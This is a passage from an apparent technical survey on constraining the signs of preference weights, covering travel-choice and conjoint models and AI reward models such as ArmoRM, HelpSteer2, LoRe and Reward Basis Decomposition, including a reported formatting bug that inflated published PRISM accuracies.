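The normal distribution fitted best, but it implied that 12% of travellers would pay to make their journey longer. It made indifferent people look like opponents, the reverse of the error a sign constraint causes. The lognormal avoided this but fitted worse, and its long tail greatly exaggerated how much some travellers would pay. Hess and colleagues also let the data determine the bounds of the SB distribution. One bound came out so close to zero that they fixed it there, which is evidence against a group of travellers who wanted longer journeys. But the SB's log-likelihood was about two points below the normal's, so choosing by fit alone would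 have led to the wrong conclusion.

Forbidding positive price weights has another advantage, because researchers estimate willingness to pay by dividing by the price weight. Suppose someone's weight on travel time is −0.01 per minute. If their price weight is −0.05 per dollar, an hour saved is worth $12. At −0.001 it is worth $600, and at +0.001 it is worth −$600. A normal distribution of price weights includes people on both sides of zero, and the average willingness to pay may not exist mathematically.

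Analysts can avoid dividing by the price weight if they assume a distribution for willingness to pay directly. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, lists four studies in which this fitted better and four in which it fitted worse. He traces the disagreement to the families of distributions used. If every weight has a fixed sign and follows a lognormal distribution, with unrestricted correlations between weights, the two approaches are the same model. Even with lognormals, though, a few price weights near zero can produce enormous values of time.

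### Reasons for a real wrong sign

Some wrong signs come from the data rather than the shape of the curve. Hess and colleagues give the example of commuters who walk to work by a longer route through a park. If the data don't record scenery, the model attributes the park's appeal to the extra minutes. Similarly, when people buy an expensive product to be seen with it, the model can attribute the appeal of prestige to the high price. In both cases, the positive weight on time or price predicts the choices correctly but misrepresents the motive, much like the negative comfort weight of the train traveller who enjoys changing trains.

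For this reason Hess and colleagues also object to distributions with a bound fixed at zero, which hide the missing variable, and prefer bounds estimated from the data. If a weight still has the wrong sign after the analyst has improved the model, they would rename it, because it no longer measures the effect of time alone. They also would not use it to value time savings.

Hess and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that anyone would pay for a longer minimum journey time. In the standard economic theory of time use, each activity has a minimum duration, and the value of saving time is the value of lowering that minimum. A traveller who enjoys the journey can still take longer than the minimum, so lowering it does them no harm, and the value of the saving may be zero but cannot be negative. Some commuters report that they prefer a long drive because it gives them time to unwind,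 but Hess and colleagues think negative estimates are more likely to be artefacts of the models than evidence against the theory.

### Constraints in market research

Market researchers face the same problem in *conjoint analysis*, which infers how much people value product features from their choices between invented products. They typically estimate each respondent's weights from a few choices, so noise alone makes some people appear to prefer higher prices. In *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into the Analysis of Conjoint Studies*, Allenby, Arora and Ginter (1995) built the expected order of feature levels into a Bayesian model and reported more plausible estimates and better predictions.

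Johnson (2000), in *Monotonicity Constraints in Choice-Based Conjoint with Hierarchical Bayes*, fitted models with and without such constraints and tested them on held-out choices. In one study, 352 people each made 18 choices between televisions, plus nine more that were used for testing. Without constraints, the model ranked adjacent price levels in the wrong order in 17% of cases. Johnson's simplest remedies *tied* the misordered levels, giving them equal worth. In a second study, 326 people chose between personal computers.

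| Study and method | Held-out accuracy | Average error in predicted market shares |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions, no constraint | 65.5% | 3.22 |
| Televisions, tying during estimation | 66.5% | 3.19 |
| Televisions, lognormal | 66.1% | 3.12 |
| Computers, no constraint | 65.9% | 5.97 |
| Computers, tying during estimation | 66.9% | 5.50 |
| Computers, lognormal | 67.8% | 6.07 |

Most of the constrained methods improved accuracy slightly, but their effect on market shares was less consistent. Johnson cites marketing researcher Dick Wittink's explanation that constraints reduce random error in each person's weights but introduce bias. Both affect predictions for individuals, so those predictions improve when constraints remove a lot of random error and add only a little bias. In market shares, random errors largely cancel out across respondents, while bias remains.

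These averages don't show how the constraints affected accuracy for people who really opposed a constrained feature. Johnson concedes that some respondents might want a smaller screen or simpler electronics, but reports accuracy only for the whole sample. If 5% of respondents opposed a feature, a constraint could lower accuracy by 20 percentage points for them and raise it by 2 points for everyone else, and overall accuracy would still rise by 0.9 points, about the gain Johnson found for televisions.

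Two results hint that some of the reversed preferences were real. First, the feature with the highest rate of reversals, at 24%, was channel blockout, which lets an owner block channels and which some buyers may see as a nuisance. Johnson generally got the best results when constraining price, screen size and sound quality but leaving channel blockout and picture-in-picture free. Second, another method drew 10,000 plausible sets of weights for each person and kept only those that satisfied seven order constraints on price, screen size and sound. For 13 of the 352 respondents, no set satisfied them all. Some of these people may have held the opposite preference, though noisy estimates also make it hard to satisfy seven constraints at once.

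### When non-negative weights reduce noise

Statisticians have worked out when a sign constraint should improve predictions. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimize the squared differences between predictions and data. When there are almost as many weights as data points, it fits the noise as well as the pattern. The usual remedy is a *regularizer*, such as a penalty on large weights, whose strength the analyst must choose. *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression* (Meinshausen, 2012) and *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) independently showed that requiring non-negative weights can have a similar effect without a penalty.

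When two predictors are almost identical, ordinary least squares might give one a weight of 50 and the other −49, using the tiny differences between them to match the noise. Requiring weights to be non-negative prevents them from cancelling in this way, so large weights would produce predictions far from the data.

Meinshausen's guarantee has three main conditions: the analyst knows the correct signs, the predictors are positively correlated (after reversing any whose weight should be negative), and only a few of them matter. The total error in the weights is then at most proportional to

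s × σ × √(log p / n)

where p is the number of predictors, s is the number that matter, σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of data points. Because p enters only through its logarithm, the method can work with far more predictors than data points. Meinshausen tested it on simulated networks where the task was to find hidden leaks from measurements at the outlets. In nearly all of 1,000 scenarios, adding a penalty brought no further benefit. *Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models* (2017) extends this kind of guarantee to logistic regression, the statistical form of the Bradley–Terry model.

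The benefit of a sign constraint mostly disappears when predictors are uncorrelated. Slawski and Hein show that when such predictors are fitted to pure noise, the constraint sets about half of the spurious weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The prediction error still grows in proportion to p/n, as it does for ordinary least squares. Preference data are often closer to this case than to Meinshausen's networks. The features of Johnson's televisions were combined at random, and faster trains often cost more, which makes speed and cheapness negatively correlated. Adding a reversed copy of every value removes the benefit entirely because the constraint then restricts nothing, as Slawski and Hein also note.

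If an assumed sign is wrong, more data will not correct it. Slawski and Hein prove an upper bound on the prediction error. One part of the bound shrinks as the data grow, but the other part, the error of the best non-negative weights, stays the same. For example, suppose two predictors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and their true weights are −1 and 1. The best non-negative weights are 0 and 0.5, which leave 75% of the variation unexplained and halve the second weight, even though its assumed sign was correct. Positive correlation makes the constraint useful when the signs are right, but it also spreads the error to other weights when one sign is wrong.

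A sign constraint can be worth keeping even when it is slightly wrong for someone. If a person's true weight is −0.05 and the estimate from their available choices is only accurate to within about 0.3, setting the weight to zero will usually be more accurate than using the estimate. But if the person strongly opposes the value and has a weight of −1, the constraint causes a much larger error than the noise would.

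### Price, time and contested values

The case for giving everyone the same sign is strongest when people can get rid of whatever they don't want. A shopper who pays less could throw away the money saved, so a lower price can't make them worse off unless the price affects something else, such as prestige. The theory of travel time relies on the same reasoning, since a traveller who likes long journeys can take a slower route. The argument fails for many other values. Someone who resents a neighbour's income can't get rid of it, and someone who wants a short answer has to shorten a long one themselves.

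Guidance for practitioners makes a similar distinction. Sawtooth Software's *Using Constraints in CVA/HB*, a manual for conjoint software, warns that the software's constraints apply to every respondent and recommends them only for features with an unambiguous order, such as quality, speed and price. *logitr* (2022), which describes another program for fitting these models, notes that analysts often assume a normal distribution when the sign is unclear. In their vaccine study, Hess and van Cranenburgh fixed the signs for side effects, waiting time and fees, but used normal distributions for the share of the population already vaccinated and for exemption from travel restrictions. High coverage could encourage some people to get vaccinated and lead others to think they don't need to.

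Even when a model allows both signs, its estimated wrong-sign share can still differ from the actual share of opponents, as the simulation of Canadian travellers showed. Hess and colleagues recommend estimating each respondent's weight from both the fitted distribution and that person's own choices. This may show that very few people's choices support a wrong sign, even when the model implies a sizeable wrong-sign share.

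## Published AI models that restrict the sign of value weights

Nearly everyone prefers to pay less, but developers also score chatbot answers on qualities such as verbosity, which some people want more of and others want less of. Some developers have restricted the signs of their weights anyway and then had to work around the restriction. In their models, a negative weight can enter a formula even though its official weights are all positive.

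### How ArmoRM subtracts verbosity

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that scores chatbot answers on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, honesty, safety, code readability and verbosity. A small *gating network* takes the user's prompt as input and outputs one weight per objective. Its last step is a softmax, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The weights vary with the prompt rather than with the person. For example, safety should get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when it asks for help with mathematics.

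Most of the objectives turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues saw that non-negative weights would pass this bias on to the final reward. The reason is simple. If gᵢ is the weight on objective i, rᵢ is its score and v is the verbosity score, then

Cov(g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … , v) = g₁Cov(r₁, v) + g₂Cov(r₂, v) + …

If every covariance on the right is positive, no list of non-negative weights that sum to one can bring the total down to zero. The remedy was to adjust each objective before weighting it:

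rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢv

Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4. For the verbosity objective itself, this means λ = 1, which removes it. Multiplying out the weighted sum of the other objectives gives

R = (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + …) − (g₁λ₁ + g₂λ₂ + …)v

Suppose the gating network puts 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on correctness, and their λs are 0.3 and 0.2. The reward is then 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × correctness − 0.26 × verbosity. Both outputs of the gating network are positive, but the model's weight on verbosity is negative.

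A reward can have this negative weight without penalizing long answers overall. Suppose the helpfulness score equals true helpfulness plus 0.3 times verbosity. Subtracting 0.3 times verbosity leaves true helpfulness, so the reward no longer depends on length. When value scores overlap, even indifference to a value can require a negative weight on it, and opposition requires a more negative one.

ArmoRM can therefore be roughly neutral about length but has no direct way to penalize it further when a prompt needs a short answer. The neutrality is only approximate because Wang, Xiong and colleagues used rank correlation, which can reappear when uncorrelated scores are added together. The subtraction also corrects only for verbosity. Complexity, another of the 19 objectives, rates how difficult the language is. An explanation for a six-year-old needs simpler language, but the gating network can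 only lower the weight on complexity towards zero. Objectives such as instruction following can partly compensate because their scores depend on the prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same language model scored 83.6. The paper doesn't report a score for ArmoRM without the subtraction, so it is unknown how much the subtraction contributed to this gain.

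### A hand-set formula and a searched one

A team at the chip company NVIDIA used neither the simplex nor a gating network. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained reward models that give each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To create training data for a chatbot, they generated ten answers to each prompt and kept the best and worst according to a fixed formula:

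0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Verbosity gets no weight, and this seems to have been enough to keep answers from growing. After training on these pairs, the chatbot's average answer fell from 1,532 characters to 1,492. One likely reason is that the other scores did little to favor longer answers. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, compared with 0.26 in the older HelpSteer dataset, which supplied ArmoRM's verbosity objective.

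When Wang, Dong and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, they searched for the best weights and found negative weights for verbosity.

| Use of the weights | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training answers | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the Llama 3 70B reward model | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 |
| Testing the Nemotron-4 340B reward model | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

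The 0.3 in the last row corrects an apparent misprint, "0, 3". With these weights, the Nemotron model reached 92.0% and led the benchmark in June 2024. The network outputs the five scores separately and the scoring formula applies the negative weight, so anyone using the network can choose a different weight.

These weights describe a benchmark rather than a person. The search apparently maximized accuracy on RewardBench, so the verbosity weight of −0.33 suggests that the wordier answer in a pair was more often the worse one when the other scores were equal. Complexity and verbosity probably also rise together, in which case their opposite weights partly cancel. Even so, a sign constraint would have ruled out the best weights the search found.

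The annotators' instructions help explain why verbosity has no natural sign. In one example, the question is whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3 and 2. The verbosity scale runs from succinct to wordy, with an average length in the middle. SteerLM, another method in the paper, gives the chatbot target scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues got better answers with targets of 2 for verbosity and complexity than with targets of 4, while keeping the other three targets at 4. A target of 2 is closer to an ideal point than to a positive or negative weight.

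### Learning the values of Swiss train travellers

ArmoRM and the HelpSteer2 formulas apply the same preferences to every user. The train study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fits separate weights to groups of people. Each of the 388 travellers chose nine times between two routes, making 3,492 choices in all. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

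The grounding consists of three small neural networks, one each for time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. Each takes all four attributes as input and outputs a score. Training pushes the networks to agree with the timetable and fare rules described earlier. In the 28% of comparisons where neither route had both fewer changes and a shorter interval, the comfort network could rank the two routes either way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the share of rule-based comparisons that a grounding gets right its *coherence*. Whenever coherence falls below its best level so far, training increases the penalty for breaking the rules, which gives the rules priority over the travellers' choices.

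The clustering step repeatedly assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, then adjusts the weights and the networks to fit the new groups. Softmax keeps every weight positive. An outer search occasionally adds or removes a group at random and favours solutions whose groups make clearly different choices.

The model represented 80.7% of choices with one group, putting nearly all its weight on comfort, and 84.5% with three. Besides the large comfort group described earlier, it found about 88 travellers with an average weight of 0.70 on time and 38 with 0.89 on cost. Business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. The model did not use trip purpose, so this is good evidence that its positive weights captured real differences.

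Using three groups gives a modest gain of about one extra choice for every three travellers. This figure may overstate the gain, because the method was scored on the same choices it used to assign people to groups, and the study describes no held-out choices.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the choices alone. They treated the choices as if one person had made them all, and did not require the network's value scores to follow the rules. The network matched 96.4% of the choices, but its value scores agreed with the rules at most about half the time.

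| Model | Groups | Choices represented | Coherence for time, cost and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding first, then weights | 1 | 75.0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Grounding and weights together | 1 | 80.7% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Grounding and weights together | 3 | 84.5% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Weaker penalty for breaking the rules | 1 | 89.5% | 64%, 90%, 95% |
| Weaker penalty for breaking the rules | 3 | 86.4% | 92%, 79%, 90% |
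| Choices alone | 1 | 96.4% | About 50% or less for each |

### Why the gap does not measure the cost of positive weights

The 12-point gap between 84.5% and 96.4% may not be due to travellers who wanted less of some value, because the network trained on choices alone also had a single reward function for everyone. Such a function cannot fit both a supporter and an opponent of comfort if they face the same two routes, but it can if they face different routes, and here each traveller judged different pairs. The three networks together have about 2,700 adjustable numbers, so the model could have memorized many of the 3,492 choices. Without held-out choices, we cannot tell how much of the 96.4% is due to memorization.

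Part of the gap may also come from the spacing of the value scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with two values, in which option 1 scores (1, 0), option 2 scores (0, 1), and someone prefers option 1 to option 2 and option 2 to option 3. If option 3 scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit these preferences. If it scores (0.3, 0.7) instead, the order of the options on each value is unchanged, so the grounding is just as coherent. But preferring option 1 to option 2 requires the first weight to be larger, and preferring option 2 to option 3 now requires the second to be larger. No weights of any sign satisfy both, so allowing negative weights wouldn't help. In the train data, learning the grounding and weights together instead of one after the other raised the fit from 75.0% to 80.7%, although coherence was perfect and the weights were positive in both cases.

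Loosening the grounding, with a weaker penalty for breaking the rules, improved the fit further. The one-group model represented 89.5% of choices, which closes more than half of the gap between 80.7% and 96.4% while keeping the weights positive. The three-group version represented only 86.4%, even though all three groups could have the same weights as the single group. Either the search missed a better solution or keeping the groups distinct reduced accuracy, so differences of a few points here don't mean much.

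However, positive weights on a loose grounding don't prove that the sign constraint was harmless, because the grounding can absorb a sign error by changing what a value means. Suppose a group has true weights of 0.3 on time efficiency and −0.2 on comfort. The constraint forbids the second weight, but the network for time efficiency can drift until its score equals time efficiency minus twice comfort. Positive weights of 0.3 on this score and 0.4 on comfort then give

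0.3 × (time − 2 × comfort) + 0.4 × comfort = 0.3 × time − 0.2 × comfort

The group's opposition to comfort is now hidden inside a score labelled "time efficiency". ArmoRM's verbosity subtraction uses the same algebra, but its designers wrote it down, whereas a neural network can learn such a subtraction unnoticed. In the loosened one-group model, the time score was inconsistent with the timetable in 36% of comparisons, so the model's weight of 0.154 on "time efficiency" is hard to interpret.

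A grounding shared by everyone cannot hide every sign error in this way. If the comfort score reverses to fit one person who opposes comfort, it becomes wrong for all the supporters who face similar routes. This drift hides sign errors best when most people oppose the value or when the opposition concerns only certain kinds of route.

Even a perfectly coherent comfort network can still drift somewhat, because the rules didn't cover 28% of the comfort comparisons and the network also took time and cost as inputs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this is why the one-group model put nearly all the weight on comfort.

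A cleaner test would freeze the grounding, replace the softmax with signed weights and compare the two versions on held-out choices. The difference would probably be small for these travellers, since few people want a slower or more expensive train. The result would provide little evidence about values on which people disagree.

### Two follow-ups that kept positive weights

Two later papers extend the method from single choices to sequences of actions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) infer the value weights of simulated firefighters and drivers from their behaviour, assuming the weights are positive. Their model explicitly excludes agents who want less of a value but allows agents who are indifferent to one.

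The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. For drivers, it sometimes found different weights that led to practically the same routes. For a driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 on sustainability, comfort and efficiency, the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. None of the simulated agents had a negative weight, so these experiments didn't test how the method handles one.

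The second follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), returns to groups. Its method learns a separate *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, for each group and collects new comparisons from simulated agents during training. In a driving simulation, it represented 90.8% of held-out comparisons, while the 2025 algorithm represented only 77.1%, which is another reason for caution about the fit to the Swiss choices.

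The weights still pass through a softmax, so they are positive, and this now also affects which behaviour counts as good. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues assume that all values are worth promoting and therefore look for *Pareto-efficient* policies. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. With positive weights, the best policy is always Pareto-efficient, because doing better on one value without doing worse on the others raises the reward. With a negative weight, the same improvement may lower the reward, so the best policy for someone who opposes comfort may be one that the evaluation counts as inefficient. The paper's suggestions for future work include non-linear value systems and groundings that differ between agents, but not negative weights.

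### Simplex weights in model merging

Model merging builds the simplex into the chatbot itself. Developers start from one base model, train a separate expert for each reward, and combine the experts' parameters into a new model. If θₜ stands for the parameters of expert t, the merged model is

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

where the coefficients λₜ are usually non-negative and sum to one. Someone who cares equally about two rewards gets the midpoint between two experts. This saves training a new model for every user.

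In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate merging coefficients from a user's choices between pairs of answers. They start with a prior that treats all rewards alike, update it with the Bradley–Terry formula, and use the average of the resulting simplex weights. After 100 choices from each simulated user, the personalized models beat an equal merge of all experts in 91.7% of decided comparisons on summaries of radiology reports, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories.

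The method can respond only weakly to a user who opposes a reward. The radiology library has 29 experts, so each starts with a coefficient of about 0.034. The method can lower the coefficient for the opposed reward almost to zero and share the 0.034 among the other experts, but it cannot push the model away from what that reward's expert learned.

The simplex constraint also has an engineering reason here. The experts are *LoRA adapters*, which store each change to the base model as a product of two small matrices, BA. Shen and colleagues merge the two matrices separately. With a single expert and a coefficient of −0.5, this would give

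(−0.5B)(−0.5A) = 0.25BA

so the merge would add some of the expert's change instead of subtracting it. To use negative coefficients properly, one has to multiply the matrices first and then combine the products.

Shen and colleagues allowed signed coefficients in one of their comparison methods, an adaptation of a technique called Spectral Souping. Users often preferred its outputs to those of the simplex method. But the two methods also merged the experts differently, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signs. Another comparison method fitted unrestricted weights to the user's choices and then passed them through a softmax. This turns a clearly negative weight into a small positive one, which discards the information that matters for someone who opposes a value.

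The limits on how experts can be merged are separate from what people want. Shen and colleagues note that even accurate preference weights don't guarantee the intended behaviour when used as merging coefficients. A developer could therefore estimate signed preference weights first, then look for the allowed merge that best fits them. The merged model might still be unable to give someone who opposes a value the answers they want, but the developer would at least know that the person opposes it.

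## Tests that compare signed and non-negative weights for language-model users

Algebra can identify the people a sign constraint excludes, but finding out how common they are among chatbot users requires data. The most direct evidence comes from comparing two methods that build rewards in the same way but differ in the signs they allow. LoRe (Bose and colleagues) gives each user simplex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, while Reward Basis Decomposition (Eldagla and colleagues, 2026) allows weights of any sign. With a single basis reward, the signed model predicts simulated users with opposite tastes far better. Nobody has yet found an advantage on real users that comes from the signs.

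### How LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition work

Both methods start from an existing reward model and leave it unchanged. It converts a prompt and an answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, the *embedding* e. Each basis reward is a direction in this space, a list of 4,096 coefficients that turns the embedding into a single score. If the columns of V hold the bases and wᵤ is the list of weights for user u, that user's reward is

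r = e · Vwᵤ

LoRe learns the bases and the weights together from many users' choices. Bose and colleagues picked the number of bases, from 2 to 50, by checking predictions on validation data.

Reward Basis Decomposition, as mentioned earlier, splits the weights into two parts:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

Everyone shares the population part w̄, and δᵤ is user u's personal departure from it. The fit minimizes

average penalty per choice + λ₁‖Vw̄‖² + λ₂ × average of ‖Vδᵤ‖²

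where λ₁ and λ₂ limit the size of the shared reward and of the personal departures. This split makes a simple test possible. After fitting the model, one can set every δᵤ to zero and see whether it predicts held-out choices less well. If it doesn't, the personal weights contribute nothing to prediction, whatever their signs.

### Simulated users with opposite tastes

Eldagla and colleagues first tried both methods on 60 simulated users. Each user liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others. A language model wrote 1,200 answers to 60 prompts, covering the high and low ends of every concept, and the users chose between these answers in 14,400 pairs. All users judged the same pool of answers. If each user had judged answers written specially for them, a single shared direction could have predicted the choices just from which answers were shown. Users disagreed on 37% of the distinct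 pairs.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.0% |
| One fitted direction for everyone | 52.2% |
| LoRe, one basis | 50.9% |
| Signed model, one basis | 89.0% |
| LoRe, two bases | 88.8% |
| Direction fitted to each user | 91.1% |

The LoRe and signed-model rows average three runs, while the other rows come from a single split of the data.

LoRe was certain to fail with one basis, because its single weight must equal 1, which gives all users the same reward. With two bases, it came within 0.2 points of the one-basis signed model, as expected if the second basis acts as a reversed copy of the first. The test therefore confirms that the algebraic predictions hold under noisy fitting. It isn't evidence against LoRe as published, because Bose and colleagues always used at least two bases.

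The simulated users also suit a one-basis signed model unusually well. If their tastes varied independently across ten concepts, one signed direction should predict them poorly. Its 89% accuracy suggests that they disagree mostly along a single line from supporters to opponents, while real disagreements may be more scattered.

Predicting choices was also easier than recovering tastes. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each user's fitted direction was closer to that user's true direction than to anyone else's. The signed model did better than LoRe by 16 percentage points on average, and in 10 of 12 paired runs. But about half of its fitted directions were closer to another user's true direction, so a model that predicts choices well can still be wrong about which values a person opposes.

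### Real users in Community Alignment

Community Alignment is a dataset in which about 15,000 people in five countries chose between chatbot answers. Eldagla and colleagues kept the English-language data, dropped people with fewer than 50 usable pairs, and sampled 200 of the rest. The median user had 225 pairs.

| Model | Accuracy on training choices | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | – | 64% |
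| LoRe, five or more bases | 99.5% | 61% |
| Signed model, five or more bases | 72.5% | 67% |

The signed model beat the existing reward model by 0.030, and LoRe did worse than it by 0.032. LoRe matched almost every training choice, so the sign constraint can't have prevented it from fitting these users, and the gap isn't clear evidence for signed weights. LoRe memorized the users' choices instead of learning tastes that carried over to new ones. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to regularization, since their own model penalized large rewards and LoRe ran without a penalty. They ran LoRe that way because it matches LoRe's published objective and favours LoRe most.

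The one-basis results support the same conclusion. Here LoRe has little room to memorize, and it came within 0.4 points of the existing reward model. The signed model still scored about 3 points higher than LoRe. With only one basis, a negative weight reverses all of a user's predictions, so signs could explain this difference only if many users had negative weights. Only 13 of the 1,000 fits (200 users in each of five runs) had one. Removing the personal terms from the one-basis model also left its accuracy practically unchanged, so the 3 points must come from a better shared direction.

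The 13 reversals could come from as few as three people, each reversed in several runs, or from as many as 13, so they are not a count of opponents. More importantly, a reversed user's choices go against the crowd's taste as a whole. A user who likes accuracy as much as everyone else but wants shorter answers would usually keep a positive weight on the one shared direction.

With more bases, personal terms could represent this user, but setting them all to zero still changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Eldagla and colleagues suspected that their penalty might be suppressing real differences between people, so they tried nine strengths, including zero. None produced a measurable gain, and restricting the test to the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or to the 37 with at least 250, didn't either.

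They also fitted the model to 140 users and adapted it to 60 new ones. The population direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. Adapting to each person's choices lowered accuracy, to 65.4% with five choices and 66.1% with 50, because the personal terms mostly fitted noise when there was little data.

### PRISM and a planted disagreement

PRISM contains feedback on chatbot answers from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Eldagla and colleagues describe its prompts as value-laden. They used data from 1,029 of these people, with roughly a tenth as much data per person as in Community Alignment. The population direction predicted 63.3% of held-out choices, and the existing reward model predicted 59.0%. A direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else did. In the simulated population, a user's own direction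 was 40 points better than another user's.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could detect disagreement in such sparse data by planting an artificial disagreement between two groups of PRISM users. They picked a direction in the embedding space and, in every pair, replaced the difference between the chosen and rejected answers along that direction with a new one. The new difference favoured the direction in one group and its reverse in the other. With 15 pairs per user, held-out accuracy was 0.54 without a planted difference and about 0.83 with one half as long as the typical gap between two embeddings. Using a single direction for everyone kept accuracy at 0.57 because the two groups' preferences cancelled out.

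This control shows that 15 pairs can be enough to find opposite groups, which rules out one explanation for the missing personal effect. But the planted disagreement was very strong. If the gap between two answers were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, its typical size along any one direction would be 1/64 of its total length. The planted difference was half the total length, about 32 times as large, and it matched the group's taste in every pair. Real embeddings aren't spread so evenly, so the true ratio may be smaller. Eldagla and colleagues tested only one other strength, which was eight times as large, so the control doesn't show how weak a disagreement the method could detect.

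### A formatting error behind earlier results

Bose and colleagues reported a large benefit from personal weights on PRISM. Their method, LoRe, predicted 71.0% of choices with only about four training examples per person, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model shared by all users. It did equally well on people whose choices were not used to learn the bases.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found that it stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. The rejected answers therefore reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. The held-out choices had the same punctuation, so testing on them didn't expose the problem. With the error, held-out accuracy was about 98%. With both answers in the same format, it fell to about 59%, no better than the existing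 reward model.

The error also made all the bases converge on the direction that detected the punctuation. When all bases are the same, any weights that sum to one give the same reward, so accuracy under these conditions is not evidence about personal tastes or the signs of the weights. Eldagla and colleagues also found that the code meant to keep the bases close to the existing reward model's scoring direction had loaded an unrelated part of the network instead.

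Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the formatting problem had affected their published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear, since the published 71.0% is far below 98%. In a separate comparison by Lee and colleagues, which used a smaller language model, LoRe scored 60.0% on PRISM and a single shared model scored 60.1%. This suggests that little of LoRe's advantage on PRISM was real. Lee and colleagues' own method, which also uses positive weights, reached 61.8%, so personalization may have some benefit on PRISM. But their method also changes how the model learns from uncertain comparisons, and accuracy fell to 58.2% without that change. The 1.7-point gain over the shared model may therefore have little to do with differences between people.

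### Why personal weights might add nothing

The simplest reading of these results is that people in both datasets seldom disagree about whether a given quality makes an answer better or worse. They may all want accurate, fluent answers and differ mainly in how carefully they choose. In that case, a sign constraint would do almost no harm on these data, but personal weights of any kind would be nearly useless, so the results do not favor simplex weights in particular.

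Another possibility is that there are too few choices per user. The user from the beginning who picks the shorter answer 57% of the time would pick it between eight and nine times in 15 choices on average, compared with seven or eight for someone indifferent to length. Chance alone moves the count by about two, so the two people look the same. In 225 choices, the expected counts are 128 and 112.5, and chance moves them by about 7.5. The difference is just about detectable if the answers differ only in length. A model that has to work out the relevant direction from 4,096 numbers needs stronger evidence.

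Averages can also hide a small group, as in Johnson's television study. If one user in 50 gained five points from signed weights, the average would rise by only 0.1 points. On Community Alignment, the measured effect of the personal terms varied by more than that between fits, by about 0.2 points.

In 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, people chose the answer with more words 50.8% of the time. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that length doesn't predict preference, which is right for the population as a whole, but the figure would also be close to 50% if half the users liked long answers and the other half disliked them. Counting how often each user picked the longer answer would distinguish indifference from opposing preferences without a reward model. If nobody cares about length, most users with 225 pairs should pick the longer answer between 43% and 57% of the time. These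 rates should spread more widely if some users prefer long answers and others prefer short ones.

The results also depend on the choice of prompts and people. Using only English-language data from Community Alignment may have removed some disagreement between countries. PRISM has more contested subjects, but two answers to a political question can take the same position and differ in tone or detail. Choosing between them then reveals little about a person's politics. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that PRISM's users didn't judge the same prompts. We therefore can't measure how often two people made opposite choices on the same pair, as we can for the simulated users.

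Finally, the embeddings may leave out what people disagree about. They come from a model trained to predict which answers people generally prefer, and keeping features that some people like and others dislike would have helped little with that task. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their result concerns only what their method can recover from these embeddings and data.

Even when a direction is recoverable, the sign of a named value can depend on how the direction is defined. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same prompts to write pairs of texts that differed in one concept. For each model, they used the average difference between the paired texts' embeddings as the concept's direction. The two directions nearly coincided for creativity, but for repetition they pointed in partly opposite ways, although both sets of texts looked correct. The same user could therefore appear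 to oppose repetition or support it, depending on which model wrote the texts.

### Signed weights in PReF and FaST

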